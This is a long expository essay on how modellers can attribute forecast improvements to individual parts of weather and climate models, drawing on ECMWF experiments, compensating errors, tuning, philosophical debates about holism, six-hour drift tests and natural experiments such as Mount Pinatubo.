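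Published figures can also differ because modellers use different conventions. In *One Problem*, Cleveland, Smith and Collins compare Stein and Alpert's factor separation with the conventions that statisticians use for designed experiments. In the clashing model, a statistician would report the cloud formula's average effect, which is 1, while factor separation gives its pure contribution, which is 2. The statistician would also halve the interaction, to −1. To judge whether an interaction is small, a reader therefore has to check which convention the modeller used.

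### How many cases an interaction needs

Lunt and colleagues assume that the uncertainty in each simulation is negligible, because most climate models produce the same result when rerun. A weather forecast may be just as repeatable, but the test covers only a sample of days, and a forecaster wants to know how a new formula performs in general.

To estimate the uncertainty, the forecaster can calculate the interaction separately for each forecast and see how much it varies. If its standard deviation is s and there are n independent forecasts, the average interaction has a 95% margin of error of about 2s/√n. If s is 3, the margin with 76 forecasts is about 0.7. The clashing model's interaction of −2 would be clearly different from zero, but the nearly additive model's 0.2 could be anything from about −0.5 to 0.9. An interaction of 0.9 would be almost as large as the whole gain from the soil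 formula, so the forecaster could not yet safely divide the credit between the parts. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 900 forecasts. With only 20 cases, roughly the number of usable US presidential elections, the margin would be 1.3.

Dividing the credit among the parts therefore requires evidence that any interaction is small compared with their separate effects. Failing to detect an interaction is not enough, because a test on a small sample may miss a large one.

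Measuring an interaction generally takes more data than measuring a separate effect. A separate effect is the difference between two scores, but an interaction combines four, so it needs twice as many cases for the same precision if the scores' random errors are independent and equally large. Detecting an interaction a quarter as large as a separate effect then takes about 32 times as many cases as detecting the effect. Scoring every version on the same days helps, because much of each day's difficulty cancels out.

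The cases also have to be independent, and successive weather forecasts usually aren't. Bechtold, Köhler and colleagues (2008), in *Advances in Simulating Atmospheric Variability with the ECMWF model*, compared two versions of the model on more than 400 forecasts from January to October 2007, using a significance test that allowed for correlation between successive forecasts. If, for example, that correlation were 0.8 and faded steadily with time, 400 forecasts would contain about as much information as 44 independent ones. For slow tropical weather patterns, Bechtold and colleagues used 46 start dates from a single winter. Each forecast lasted 32 days, so the runs overlapped heavily, and the winter was long enough for only one or two cycles of the pattern they were studying.

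### Old convection, old radiation, and both

Northcott's weather example comes from Jung, Balsamo and colleagues (2010). *The ECMWF model climate* examines changes to the model's *parametrizations*, which are simplified formulas for processes too small for its grid. One change, introduced in November 2007, was a new scheme for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces storm clouds. The other was a new radiation scheme, in use since June 2007. Northcott describes this as a change in how the model treats ice clouds, but it also included a new calculation of incoming sunlight and a new way of representing clouds that cover only part of a grid cell.

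Jung and colleagues started with version 33R1 of the model, which contained both new schemes. They ran it again with the old convection scheme, with the old radiation scheme, and with both old schemes. Each of the four versions made the same 76 monthly forecasts, starting on the 15th of November, December, January and February in the 19 winters from 1989/90 to 2007/08. Because the starts were a month apart, neighbouring forecasts shared much less weather than forecasts started daily would have. All the runs used observed sea temperatures, so errors in forecasting the ocean could not affect the comparison.

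The new convection scheme changed the forecasts outside the tropics from the first day. Over Europe, it reduced the average error by up to about 10% in one- to four-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of the large-scale airflow. Jung and colleagues traced the effect mainly to places where cold air flows out behind large storms. The new scheme mixed the air there more vigorously, which seems to have stopped the model from strengthening some storms too much.

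The new radiation scheme worked more indirectly. It let more sunlight reach the ground, which increased convection over tropical land. Outside the tropics, it had no visible average effect on the 500-hectopascal height for about ten days. After that, its influence seems to have reached the North Atlantic through atmospheric waves that started over South America.

Jung and colleagues also made longer, seasonal runs, restoring five old parts one at a time: convection, radiation, soil, vertical mixing and the drag of hills on the wind. They did not retune the old schemes. The new radiation scheme reduced the model's shortage of rain over tropical continents, and the new convection scheme accounted for most of the later improvement in tropical rainfall. Testing every combination of changes would have taken too much computer time, so they measured only the interaction between convection and radiation,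 two of the changes they considered most important.

Jung and colleagues mapped this interaction across the tropics, averaging over days 31 to 120 of the seasonal runs. One map combines the separate effects of the two new schemes, another shows the effect of introducing both together, and a third shows the difference. The maps cover the heat that the Earth radiates to space, which is low above tall storm clouds, and a measure of air flowing outwards at high altitude. Jung and colleagues judged the first two maps to be "very similar" in general. But the interaction strengthened the response of the outgoing heat, especially over South America and the African rain belt. They also found some interaction in the high-altitude flow north of the equator, which they could not explain. They give no overall figure for the size of the interaction.

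It is also unclear whether they summed or averaged the separate responses. They say they obtained the combined effect by "averaging" them, which may just be loose wording, but testing whether two effects add up requires their sum, which is twice their average. If they used the sum, the similarity of the maps indicates a small interaction. If they used the average, a joint effect of similar size would be only about half the sum of the separate effects, and the interaction would be large.

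Northcott's description of the interaction as relatively small follows Jung and colleagues' own. His conclusion that particular changes deserve credit for particular improvements goes further, because the maps show how the model's behaviour changed, not how its errors changed. Two changes can have additive effects on a forecast without having additive effects on its error. Suppose the true temperature is 20°C and the model with both old schemes forecasts 23°C. Each new scheme alone lowers the forecast by 2°C, and together they lower it by 4°C, to 19°C, so their effects on the forecast add up. But the error falls from 3°C to 1°C whether one scheme is replaced or both are. Replacing both therefore reduces the error by 2°C, rather than the 4°C expected from adding their separate reductions, so the interaction in the error reduction is −2°C.

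Northcott's conclusion could still be right, and probably is for the short-range improvement over Europe, because the new radiation scheme barely affected average conditions there in the first ten days and so could do little to change the convection scheme's effect. But an average can hide effects on individual forecasts. Anyone with the four sets of 76 forecasts could check this by calculating the four errors and their interaction. Jung and colleagues report only how the error changed when they replaced the convection scheme.

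Northcott quotes Jung and colleagues on how hard it is to understand the effects of a change in formulation. They were discussing their seasonal runs, in which the model's processes have months to influence one another, and they give this difficulty as a reason for making the shorter forecasts. On the first day of a forecast, a new scheme has had little time to affect distant regions or set off changes elsewhere in the model. Examining the first day is another way to isolate a part, although it reveals only the part's fast effects.

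### Tracing an improvement to one formula

Jung and colleagues restored a whole convection scheme, so they tested several changes at once. The same model update had also greatly improved the simulation of the *Madden–Julian Oscillation*, a huge pattern of storm clouds and winds that travels east from the Indian Ocean into the western Pacific over 30 to 60 days. In Bechtold and colleagues' tests, a 2004 version of the model lost a quarter of the oscillation's strength within five days and about half within twenty. The November 2007 version was the first to maintain the oscillation throughout a monthly forecast. Besides the convection changes, however, that version had new formulas for vertical mixing and soil, and a new way of using observations. Bechtold and colleagues thought the convection changes were mainly responsible for the stronger tropical waves, though they could not yet fully explain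 why the new version produced them.

Hirons, Inness and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding advances in the simulation of intraseasonal variability in the ECMWF model*, separated two changes to the convection scheme. The first linked *entrainment*, the mixing of surrounding air into a rising cloud, to the humidity of that air instead of to the amount of moisture that large-scale winds were gathering in the area. The second changed the time-scale over which convection uses up the energy available to it. This had been fixed at 720 seconds at the resolution they used, and the new scheme let it vary between 720 and 10,800 seconds.

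They compared the centre's operational forecasts (OPER) with three experimental versions. CONV had the old entrainment formula and the fixed time-scale. CAPE had the new entrainment formula but kept the fixed time-scale. ENTRN had both new features but halved the humidity-dependent term, which reduced total entrainment by about a quarter.

| Comparison | What changes | What Hirons and colleagues found |
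|---|---|---|
| OPER − CONV | Both features | About three more days of skilful prediction of the oscillation |
| CAPE − CONV | Entrainment formula | Much stronger variation in tropical storm clouds, closer to satellite data in many areas |
| OPER − CAPE | Time-scale | Little effect overall |
| OPER − ENTRN | Amount of humidity-dependent entrainment | Little effect |

In forecasts five days ahead, OPER, CAPE and ENTRN produced similar patterns of cloud variation, and all three differed from CONV. CONV resembled a model from before the update, despite having much finer resolution and the new radiation scheme. Hirons and colleagues therefore attributed the improvement to the new entrainment formula, and concluded that its form mattered more than the exact amount of mixing.

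This is much more specific than crediting the whole update, but the set of versions is incomplete. Nobody ran the old entrainment formula with the variable time-scale, so we don't know how the two changes interact. Comparing CONV with CAPE and then CAPE with OPER measures the changes in only one order, and the two steps must add up to the total difference whether or not the changes interact. Suppose the error is 10 in CONV and 7 in both CAPE and OPER. We would then credit the whole improvement to entrainment, even if the variable time-scale alone would also have reduced the error to 7. The experiment supports the claim that the new entrainment formula improved the model when the time-scale was fixed, but it does not show that the improvement required the new formula.

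In a strong episode in April 2009, the two changes had opposite effects over the Indian Ocean. The new entrainment formula made the oscillation much too strong, and the variable time-scale weakened it, so the complete scheme kept it near its observed strength. The two effects may simply add up, without any interaction. For example, if one change adds 3 units of strength and the other removes 2, together they add 1. But the episode does show that when a change has a small average effect, as the time-scale does, its effect in a particular region can be larger.

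The comparison also has other limits. OPER was the forecast that the centre issued, and the centre updated its model several times during the test while the experimental versions stayed the same, so any comparison with OPER may include the effects of those updates. The forecasts from CAPE and ENTRN extended only five days, so the evidence that entrainment produced the improvement at ten days is indirect. All the versions overlapped for only about a year, from May 2008 to April 2009. Forecasters can make hundreds of forecasts in a year, but an oscillation that takes 30 to 60 days can complete at most about a dozen cycles, and it is often inactive. A year is enough to establish a large, consistent difference between versions, but it's probably too short to rule out a modest interaction.

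### What the reruns leave open about the atmosphere

The reruns directly test claims about the model, such as that the new entrainment formula strengthened the simulated oscillation. They don't directly test the corresponding claim about the world, that the humidity of the surrounding air controls how tropical storms develop and so helps to sustain the real oscillation, because no rerun changed the humidity of the real atmosphere. However, earlier research had suggested that convection schemes respond too weakly to humidity, and the ECMWF changed the formula partly for that reason. An improvement that follows from an existing hypothesis is better evidence for it than an improvement from one of many arbitrary adjustments. But the formula may still help because it offsets a fault in another part of the model.

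The interaction tests could not rule this out, because they covered so few parts. Jung and colleagues restored five parts in their seasonal runs, but tested only one of the ten possible pairs. For example, the new convection scheme and the increased drag from hills each produced more of the stationary high-pressure systems that interrupt Europe's mild winter winds. Earlier versions had simulated these systems too rarely. Without a run that restored both old parts, nobody can tell how much each effect depended on the other. Running all 32 combinations of old and new parts would show how these five work together, but it would not reveal a fault in a part that was the same in every run.

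The remaining errors are another reason for caution. Hirons and colleagues found that the operational model preserved the oscillation's winds better than its storm clouds ten days into the forecasts, although the two are thought to be closely linked in the atmosphere. They ask whether the model might be producing something like the oscillation for the wrong reasons. The variation in storm clouds also grew during the forecasts until it was too strong across the Indian Ocean.

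The observations are also not always independent of the model. Both groups relied partly on *reanalyses*, reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a forecasting model. The reanalysis that Hirons and colleagues used for winds came from an earlier version of the ECMWF model. Where observations are sparse, a reanalysis depends more on the model, which can change whether an update looks like an improvement. When Jung and colleagues compared model versions over 1962–2005, an update in 2007 seemed to make Southern Hemisphere weather slightly too active. When they used only the years from 1980 onward, for which satellite data were available, the same increase in activity was an improvement.

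## Recognising parts that improve predictions for the wrong reason

A part can improve a model's forecasts by offsetting a fault somewhere else. Suppose a cloud formula makes afternoons 3°C too warm and a soil formula makes them 3°C too cold. These faults are *compensating errors* because they cancel, leaving the forecasts right on average. If the forecasters install a perfect cloud formula, afternoons become 3°C too cold, and anyone who judges by forecast accuracy will put the faulty formula back. Judging this way can also lead forecasters to adopt a worse formula. If the old cloud formula is only 1°C too warm, the forecasts are 2°C too cold, and replacing it with one that is 3°C too warm removes the error. Testing all four combinations of old and new cloud and soil formulas would expose the problem only if somebody had already written a better soil formula.

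*Tuning* can unintentionally create compensating errors. Modellers tune a model by adjusting its uncertain settings until the output fits observations. If several parts cause an error and modellers remove it by adjusting one setting, that setting compensates for faults elsewhere in the model. Its new value improves the forecasts but may be further from the truth than the old one.

### Mountain drag and turbulent mixing

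The ECMWF ran into this problem with mountains. Air flowing over a mountain range sets off waves that rise and slow the wind higher up. Many ridges are too small for the model's grid, so a parametrization calculates their drag from an "effective" mountain height, roughly the part of the mountain that air passes over rather than around. In September 2006, as Jung and colleagues recount, the centre adopted a more physically realistic effective height. This reduced the drag, which had been slowing the wind too much over the Himalayas and the Rockies. But in long runs, the winter westerlies of the northern mid-latitudes, already too strong, became stronger. The modellers solved this in the next version by doubling the effective height, which doubled the size of the waves.

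Northcott cites this case in favour of putting prediction first, but it also shows why predictive success doesn't justify a causal reading of the part. The excessive westerlies were evidence that the model had too little drag, but not of where the missing drag should come from. The wave formula might have been too weak even with the correct height, or another source of drag might have been too small. The second possibility has some support. In June 2008, the ECMWF raised a constant in its separate scheme for the drag of small hills from 12 to 27, and this too reduced the westerly bias over the Atlantic and Europe. The doubled mountain height may therefore have been making up for weak hill drag. Restoring the original height after the increase in hill drag would test this, but Jung and colleagues don't report such a test.

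The second case concerns turbulence, which mixes heat, moisture and momentum between layers of air. The ECMWF's model, like many others, mixed stable layers more strongly than the standard theory of turbulence implies. In November 2007, the centre reduced the mixing to the theoretical values. Several features of the simulated atmosphere improved, including temperature and humidity near the ground, and forecasts for days 1 to 3 became more accurate. But simulated storms became too active, and scores for forecasts up to ten days ahead got worse.

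Jung and colleagues describe how the old mixing could have improved the ten-day scores without being right, by compensating for problems elsewhere in the model. Wind speed and direction can change sharply over distances smaller than a grid cell, and this *wind shear* generates turbulence. The modellers compared simulations at a wide range of resolutions and found about 20% too little shear near the smallest scales that the grid could represent. Adding the missing shear to the mixing formula accounted for about half of the old scheme's excess mixing relative to theory. The modellers also had to adjust the hill drag, which had worked poorly with the new mixing. The 2008 version combined these changes and performed better than the old scheme, while still mixing stable layers considerably less.

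Both repairs improved the forecasts, but the evidence is better for the missing turbulence than for the doubled mountains. The modellers had a separate reason to think the shear was missing, and its size accounted for a definite share of the excess mixing. They doubled the mountain height because the winds were wrong, so the better winds that followed aren't independent evidence for the new height.

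Fixing an error doesn't identify its cause, because several changes may fix the same error. For example, the new convection scheme of 2007 largely corrected the ECMWF model's shortage of stationary high-pressure systems over the North Pacific. But Jung and colleagues note that a more realistic description of airborne particles had brought a similar improvement in 2003, before the error returned in the next version. They also note that adding random variation to the small-scale processes had a similar effect. Particles, random variation and convection can't each have been the whole source of the error, so at least some of these changes must have worked by offsetting something else.

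### Whether anyone can divide the credit

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this difficulty affects complex climate models in general. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their argument in detail before criticising it. Climate models consist of modules for the atmosphere, clouds, land and so on. It is hard to judge each module separately because they influence one another while the model runs, so its output isn't a sum of their separate results. Modellers also develop each new module inside the existing model, and choose whatever works there. Some of these choices are *kludges*, pieces of code that work in the current model although nobody fully understands their limits. Kludges become hard to remove once later modules depend on them.

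Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that nobody can determine how much each module contributes to the model's successes and failures, which they call a particularly vicious form of holism. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016), Lenhard adds that building complex simulations inevitably involves some parametrization, tuning and kludging, so more careful programming would not remove the problem.

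The history of the ECMWF's mixing formula fits this account well. The more realistic formula at first made medium-range forecasts worse, because the modellers had developed the rest of the model alongside the old formula. It did better only after they had also changed the hill drag. However, the modellers also identified a missing process and measured how much of the excess mixing it explained, which counts against the conclusion that nobody can trace an error to its source.

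O'Loughlin makes a similar objection, pointing out that Lenhard and Winsberg admit scientists have tracked down some errors. He also thinks their evidence doesn't match their claim, because it comes from projects that compared many models from different institutions, such as one that began in 1989 and involved 31 modelling groups. These models differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of how each was built and tuned was scattered among the groups. A failure to explain why the models disagreed could therefore come from the design of the comparison, and needn't mean that a single model is impenetrable to the people who built it.

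O'Loughlin describes how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research investigated why one model produced wrong surface temperatures after a change in the emissions data. They reran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that its cloud components were the main cause. In *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), Castillo Brache also considers whether holism prevents scientists from repairing, piece by piece, models that predict implausibly large warming from carbon dioxide.

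A holist could reply that the 300 reruns showed only how the clouds behaved in combination with everything else, not whether they were wholly or only half to blame. O'Loughlin thinks this reply would rule out every diagnosis in advance, making it pointless for Lenhard and Winsberg to cite evidence from actual projects. Large interactions do leave no unique way to divide an improvement into shares, but a causal claim rarely requires exact shares. To justify the claim that unresolved shear generates turbulence, a modeller needs evidence that distinguishes it from the rival explanation that the part merely offsets a fault elsewhere.

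In *Climate Models*, Carrier and Lenhard (2019) propose a way to limit holism, though Lenhard had helped make the original argument. They accept striking confirmation by observations, independent causal arguments, and *model robustness* as support for a climate model, and use robustness to assess the model's causal core. Testing robustness means comparing models that share some assumptions and differ in others. If 20 models with the same account of how carbon dioxide traps heat all produce a warming of the right size, despite having different cloud and soil formulas, the shared account deserves more credit than any one cloud formula. Lehtinen's *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* discusses using the same strategy for models in general, to direct the support from past successes to the shared core and away from assumptions known to be false.

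Agreement among the models supports their shared core only to the extent that they differ outside it. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, warn that modelling groups may adjust their models, consciously or not, to agree with those they think are the best of the day. If all 20 groups had tuned their clouds to match the observed warming, their agreement would be weak evidence for the core, because the tuning would have produced the agreement even if the core were somewhat wrong. Carrier and Lenhard consider climate models reliable for some broad qualitative features and long-term tendencies, and for quantitative aspects of some smaller-scale mechanisms, but less reliable for probabilities, especially those of rare events.

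### The same dispute about scientific theories

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a successful theory's parts can earn credit separately. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel accurately calculated the behaviour of light while believing that light was a vibration in an ether that filled all space. There is no such ether, so the success of his theory can't show that all of it was true. In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher argued that a success supports only the assumptions that scientists needed to derive it. On his view, Fresnel's success supports his mathematics of waves but not the ether, because the derivation didn't need the ether. Stathis Psillos defended a similar position, drawing partly on the old theory that heat was a fluid called caloric. He also required the success to be novel, meaning that the theorists had not built the result into the theory.

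Kyle Stanford objected that Kitcher and Psillos could sort the parts this way only because they already knew how physics had turned out. They use today's theory both to pick out which parts of the old theory produced its successful predictions and to confirm that those parts were true, so agreement is guaranteed. Physicists working with the old theory could not have sorted its parts this way, and many of them thought light waves were inconceivable without an ether to carry them.

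Unlike Fresnel's contemporaries, modellers can rerun a model without one of its parts and see whether it still succeeds. This identifies the working parts without hindsight, but it doesn't show that they are true. The doubled mountain height was a working part, since the westerlies were too strong without it. Under Psillos's requirement of novelty, its success carries little weight because the modellers chose the height to correct the winds.

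### Retuning before comparing

The simplest check is to retune each version of the model before comparing them. Jung and colleagues did not do this when they restored old schemes, although the centre had had time to adjust the model's other settings to the new ones. For example, the new convection scheme had slightly degraded high-altitude winds in the tropics when it was introduced, so the centre had added a constant amount of entrainment to it. Jung and colleagues made no such correction to the old convection scheme when they restored it.

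This can bias the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old cloud formula makes forecasts 2°C too warm and a new one makes them 1°C too warm. The centre has adopted the new formula and adjusted a soil setting to cool the forecasts by 1°C, so their error is now zero. Restoring the old formula alone raises the error to 1°C, which makes the new formula look better. But if the centre also changes the soil setting to cool the forecasts by 2°C, the old formula does equally well. Such tuning may partly explain the new convection scheme's better forecasts over Europe.

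The bias can also favour the old part, because the comparison tends to favour whichever version the modellers tuned last. Modellers usually add a new formula to a model whose settings suit the old one, as they did with the more realistic mixing in 2007, so an early trial may underrate the new formula.

Retuning can't compensate for every fault. If the old cloud formula is 3°C too warm by day and 1°C too warm at night, no single setting of the dial corrects both. The best compromise cools the forecasts by 2°C, which leaves them 1°C too warm by day and 1°C too cool at night. If one version still predicts better after both have been tuned in the same way, over the same plausible range of settings, the tuning is unlikely to be the reason. The advantage may still come from a missing process that no dial controls, like the unresolved shear.

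### The first six hours

Rodwell and Palmer developed a test that measures a model's errors before they have had time to spread and offset one another. A weather forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines new observations with the previous forecast. If a model systematically cools some layer of the air too much, each forecast drifts colder within hours, and the next observations correct the analysis upward. A perfect model would need no correction on average, provided the observations were unbiased. The average drift over the first few hours therefore measures the model's faults.

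To estimate the drift, they started a forecast every six hours for 31 days around January 2005, and averaged the drift over about the first six hours of all 124 forecasts. The four starts per day covered the whole cycle of day and night, which would otherwise have obscured the result. The drift is the sum of the heating and cooling by each process, such as convection, radiation and rising air, so they could see which of these had changed.

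Compensating errors are unlikely to go undetected in this test, because they would have to cancel at every location and altitude. Convection is strongest over tropical land and radiation matters most elsewhere, so a fault in one seldom has the same pattern as a fault in the other. Rodwell and Palmer concede that cancellation is possible but consider complete cancellation very unlikely.

They tried the method on versions of the ECMWF model with altered parts. One version cut turbulent entrainment in storm clouds to a fifth of its usual value. Another used a revised cloud scheme that the centre was considering at the time.

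| Version | Average size of temperature drift, whole globe (°C per day) | Amazon rainfall on day 5 (mm per day) | Amazon cloud cover on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.38 | 5.8 | 78% |
| Entrainment cut to a fifth | 0.61 | 6.1 | 75% |
| Revised cloud scheme | 0.38 | 6.6 | 60% |
| Observed | – | 7.1 | 77% |

The version with low entrainment drifted much faster than the control, and its storm clouds clearly released too much heat over the Amazon. By day 5, however, its rainfall and cloud cover there looked about as good as the control's, because other processes had reacted to the fault. Its overall five-day forecasts were worse, so a conventional score would have revealed a problem but not its cause. The same version passed a conventional test of how well it simulated the present climate.

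This matters for predictions of global warming. A large public computing project ran thousands of versions of a British climate model, and some warmed by 11°C or more when carbon dioxide doubled. In *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, Rodwell recalls that every version above 6°C included the same fivefold cut in entrainment. The highest estimate could be halved if the British model with this cut would also fail the six-hour test, but Rodwell and Palmer ran that test on the ECMWF model.

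The method can detect only faults that act within hours, so it cannot test how a model handles slow changes in oceans or ice sheets. It also needs enough observations to correct the model's forecast. In a region without any, the analysis would repeat the forecast and there would be no drift to measure, however bad the model. Even where observations exist, the analysis depends on the model. At one level above the Amazon, for example, the analysed air was noticeably drier with low entrainment than in the control. Rodwell and Palmer therefore produced a separate set of analyses for each version of the model, because using the control's analyses for all of them would have biased the comparison against the other versions.

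Interactions don't disappear entirely in the first hours either. Rodwell and Palmer found that tripling the entrainment changed the temperature drift by 0.19°C per day, and doubling the size of ice particles changed it by 0.03°C. The interaction between the two was also 0.03°C, although sampling error may have inflated that figure. Most of the joint effect can still be attributed to entrainment, but an interaction as large as the ice effect itself makes it hard to say much about the ice.

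They use the method to evaluate changes that someone has already made, not to search for unknown faults. But an earlier version, which Klinker and Sardeshmukh published in 1992, did reveal problems in the ECMWF's scheme for mountain wave drag. Faults in temperature are harder to trace this way, possibly because several independent faults tend to occur together.

### Observing what the part produces

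Researchers can also compare a part's output with measurements of the process it represents. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) recommends testing a climate model's components separately because running the whole model can reveal a problem, but the model's complexity makes its source hard to find.

Such a comparison suggests that the revised cloud scheme in the table improved predicted rainfall at least partly for the wrong reason. The scheme brought rainfall over the Amazon closer to the observed value, but it made cloud cover, its direct output, less accurate. Cloud cover there fell from 78% to 60%, while satellites showed 77%. Rodwell and Palmer suggest that the model may have needed a better account of how clouds affect radiation, rather than a different amount of cloud.

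Jung and colleagues report that soil moisture in the ECMWF's new soil scheme agreed better with measurements at field sites, and that the scheme's year-to-year variations matched an eight-year record satisfactorily. Yet the scheme had only a small effect on the simulated climate. These comparisons are better evidence that the soil scheme represents its process correctly than there is for the mountain scheme, although doubling the mountain height improved the forecasts far more.

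Where enough measurements exist, scientists can substitute them for the part's output. O'Loughlin describes a 1995 study by Gleckler and colleagues of 15 atmosphere models. The researchers calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to balance each model's energy budget. For some models, heat in much of the Southern Hemisphere would have had to flow in the wrong direction, away from the pole. The researchers suspected the clouds. When they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed effect and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed in the right direction.

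Substituting observations is more informative than substituting another formula. If the simulated clouds had been right, using the observed values would have changed nothing. If their error had been cancelling another one, the result would have got worse. The result improved, so the researchers had good reason to think that the simulated clouds were wrong and that their error had affected the result, at least for the group of models as a whole.

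Modellers can't directly observe the output of many parts. An effective mountain height is a device for calculating drag, and no instrument records the rate at which air enters every tropical storm. They have to check a relationship that the part should produce instead. For example, the new entrainment formula should make heavy rain rarer in dry air, so they can compare the model's rainfall at each humidity level with observations. This comparison is more specific than an overall forecast score, but other parts of the model also affect it.

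### Conditions outside the tuning

Errors that cancel each other under the conditions in which modellers tuned a model may stop cancelling when those conditions change. The ECMWF encountered this in 2006, when it increased the number of vertical layers in its model from 60 to 91. The change revealed that the simulated climate was sensitive to vertical resolution, which Jung and colleagues attribute to a combination of the model's assumptions about ice in clouds and its method of solving the cloud equations. The centre had to revise both, although its forecasts with 60 layers had not shown a need to.

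Keeping some data out of the tuning is a weaker safeguard than it seems. O'Loughlin cites the philosopher Wendy Parker's point that modellers usually already know the observations and may make reasonable choices with them in mind, even if they never formally fit the model to them. Testing a model on last winter's weather after tuning it on the winter before also repeats most of the conditions that let its errors cancel. If the cloud part errs 3°C warm and the soil part 3°C cold in every normal winter, testing on another normal winter won't reveal either error.

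A test is useful if the two suspected faults should respond to it differently. A winter with very little cloud would shrink the cloud error and leave the soil error almost unchanged, so the forecasts would turn out too cold. A large volcanic eruption is a more drastic change, because it dims sunlight over much of the globe for a year or more, whatever settings the modellers have chosen.

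## Finding a natural experiment that bears on a single part

A large volcanic eruption tests almost all of a climate model at once, because nearly every part responds to the change in sunlight. To learn about a single part, a modeller needs an event that changed the factor that part represents, and a way to estimate what would have happened without the event.

The effect of air pollution on clouds is a good example, because its strength varies widely between climate models. *Aerosols* are tiny particles in the air, such as the sulphate particles that form from the sulphur dioxide in volcanic gas and ship exhaust. Cloud droplets form on them, so a cloud with more aerosols spreads its water over more, smaller droplets. If a volcano began to release sulphur dioxide near the sea surface, a modeller might want to use it to test a model's droplet formula.

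### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

In invented figures, the average droplet radius in the affected region falls from 14 micrometres before the eruption to 12 during it. The volcano may not have caused the whole fall, because the season and the weather affect droplets too. In a similar region that the plume didn't reach, the radius falls from 14 to 13.8. The *difference-in-differences* method treats the change in the unaffected region as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and subtracts it:

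effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

= (12 − 14) − (13.8 − 14) = −1.8

The volcano therefore reduced the radius by about 1.8 micrometres, provided that the droplets in both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Statisticians call this the *parallel trends* assumption. If the satellite always reads 2 micrometres too high, or one region always has larger droplets, the subtraction removes the discrepancy.

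The modeller then runs the model with and without the droplet formula, and runs each version with and without the volcano's emissions. Suppose the emissions change the radius by −1.7 in the version with the formula and by −0.1 in the version without it, because the plume also dims the sunlight a little. The observed change of −1.8 would favour the version with the formula. If that version had predicted −3.5, the formula would have the direction of the effect right but make it roughly twice as strong as it should be.

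### Four conditions and how to check them

The event has to be unrelated to other causes of the outcome. Volcanoes don't erupt in response to the weather, so they are better candidates than power stations, which burn more fuel in cold spells. But random timing balances the other causes only on average, over many events. The modeller has one eruption, and it may have coincided with unusual winds. She can compare wind, humidity and sea temperature in the two regions before and during the eruption. She can also apply the same formula to years without an eruption. If the previous twelve Octobers gave "effects" between −0.4 and 0.5, then −1.8 is unlikely to be ordinary variation, but if several of them gave −1.5 or lower, ordinary variation could easily explain it.

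The event also has to affect the outcome through the factor that the part represents. An eruption releases heat and ash as well as sulphur dioxide. If the droplets shrank because the sea surface cooled, the result doesn't test the droplet formula. The modeller can check intermediate steps, such as whether the number of droplets rose along the plume's path before the sea had time to cool. The method of *instrumental variables*, which uses an outside source of variation to estimate an effect, relies on the same condition.

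Comparison cases must be free of the event's influence. If a thin part of the plume reached the second region and caused the whole of its 0.2-micrometre fall, the true effect is −2 micrometres rather than −1.8. The modeller can track the plume by satellite and repeat the calculation with a more distant region, although the weather there is less likely to have followed the same course.

Finally, the part has to lead to a prediction that its rivals don't make. A measurement of −1.8 with a margin of error of 0.4 can distinguish −1.7 from −0.1, but not from the −1.6 of a rival formula. The choice of outcome also matters, because a model can brighten its clouds by shrinking the droplets or by adding water. A measurement of brightness may therefore fit two versions that predict completely different changes in the droplets. Before looking at the observations, the modeller should run all the versions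 and see whether their predictions differ by more than the measurement error.

### Events that only resemble experiments

Political scientists have misused the term "natural experiment" in many ways. In *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*, Sekhon and Titiunik (2012) examined four examples from the literature and found that, in each one, random assignment of the event was not enough to give an unbiased estimate of its effect. An unbiased estimate required further assumptions, which were doubtful.

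The misdelivered windscreen covers show how this can happen. If the supermarket mistakenly sent them to a random half of the town's households, a researcher can fairly compare that half with the other. But if the researcher compared it with households in the next town, where the cars are older and their radiators crack more often, the covers would seem to protect radiators. The random assignment only made households within the first town comparable.

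Often nobody knows that the assignment was random. Sekhon and Titiunik, citing the political scientist Thad Dunning, explain that an event affects some people and not others, and the researcher assumes that it did so as if at random. *Lines of Demarcation* argues that only historical evidence about how the event came about can support this assumption, so a natural experiment is no more credible than that evidence. For example, researchers might compare sabotage on the two sides of a wartime border to learn how different kinds of government affect resistance. If the army that drew the border kept the main railways on its own side, saboteurs had more targets there, whoever governed. Researchers might learn this from the army's records, but not from more data on sabotage.

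### Mount Pinatubo and the water-vapour feedback

In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent a huge amount of sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it formed particles that spread around the world and cooled the climate. *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, 2002) used this cooling to test a single part of a climate model, its *water-vapour feedback*. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and water vapour traps heat. The amount of vapour therefore rises and falls with temperature, which amplifies both warming and cooling. In climate models, this feedback roughly doubles the surface warming caused by greenhouse gases, but scientists had argued for more than a decade about whether the models represented it correctly.

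Soden and colleagues simulated the five years from January 1991 three times with the volcanic particles and three times without them. The difference between the two sets of runs was the model's response to the eruption. They then repeated the simulations with the feedback switched off, by leaving changes in water vapour out of the model's calculation of escaping heat.

| | Average global cooling of the lower atmosphere, June 1991 to December 1995 |
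|---|---|
| Model with the feedback | 0.31°C |
| Model without the feedback | 0.19°C |
| Observed | 0.30°C |
| Observed, after removing the influence of El Niño | 0.33°C (± 0.03) |

The feedback amplified the simulated cooling by about 60%, and without it the model could not reproduce the cooling that satellites had measured.

This result would have meant little if the simulated eruption had been the wrong strength. A model without the feedback would also have cooled by about 0.3°C if the eruption's effect on incoming and escaping energy had been 60% too strong. Soden and colleagues therefore compared the simulated changes in absorbed sunlight and escaping heat with satellite measurements and found that the two were very similar.

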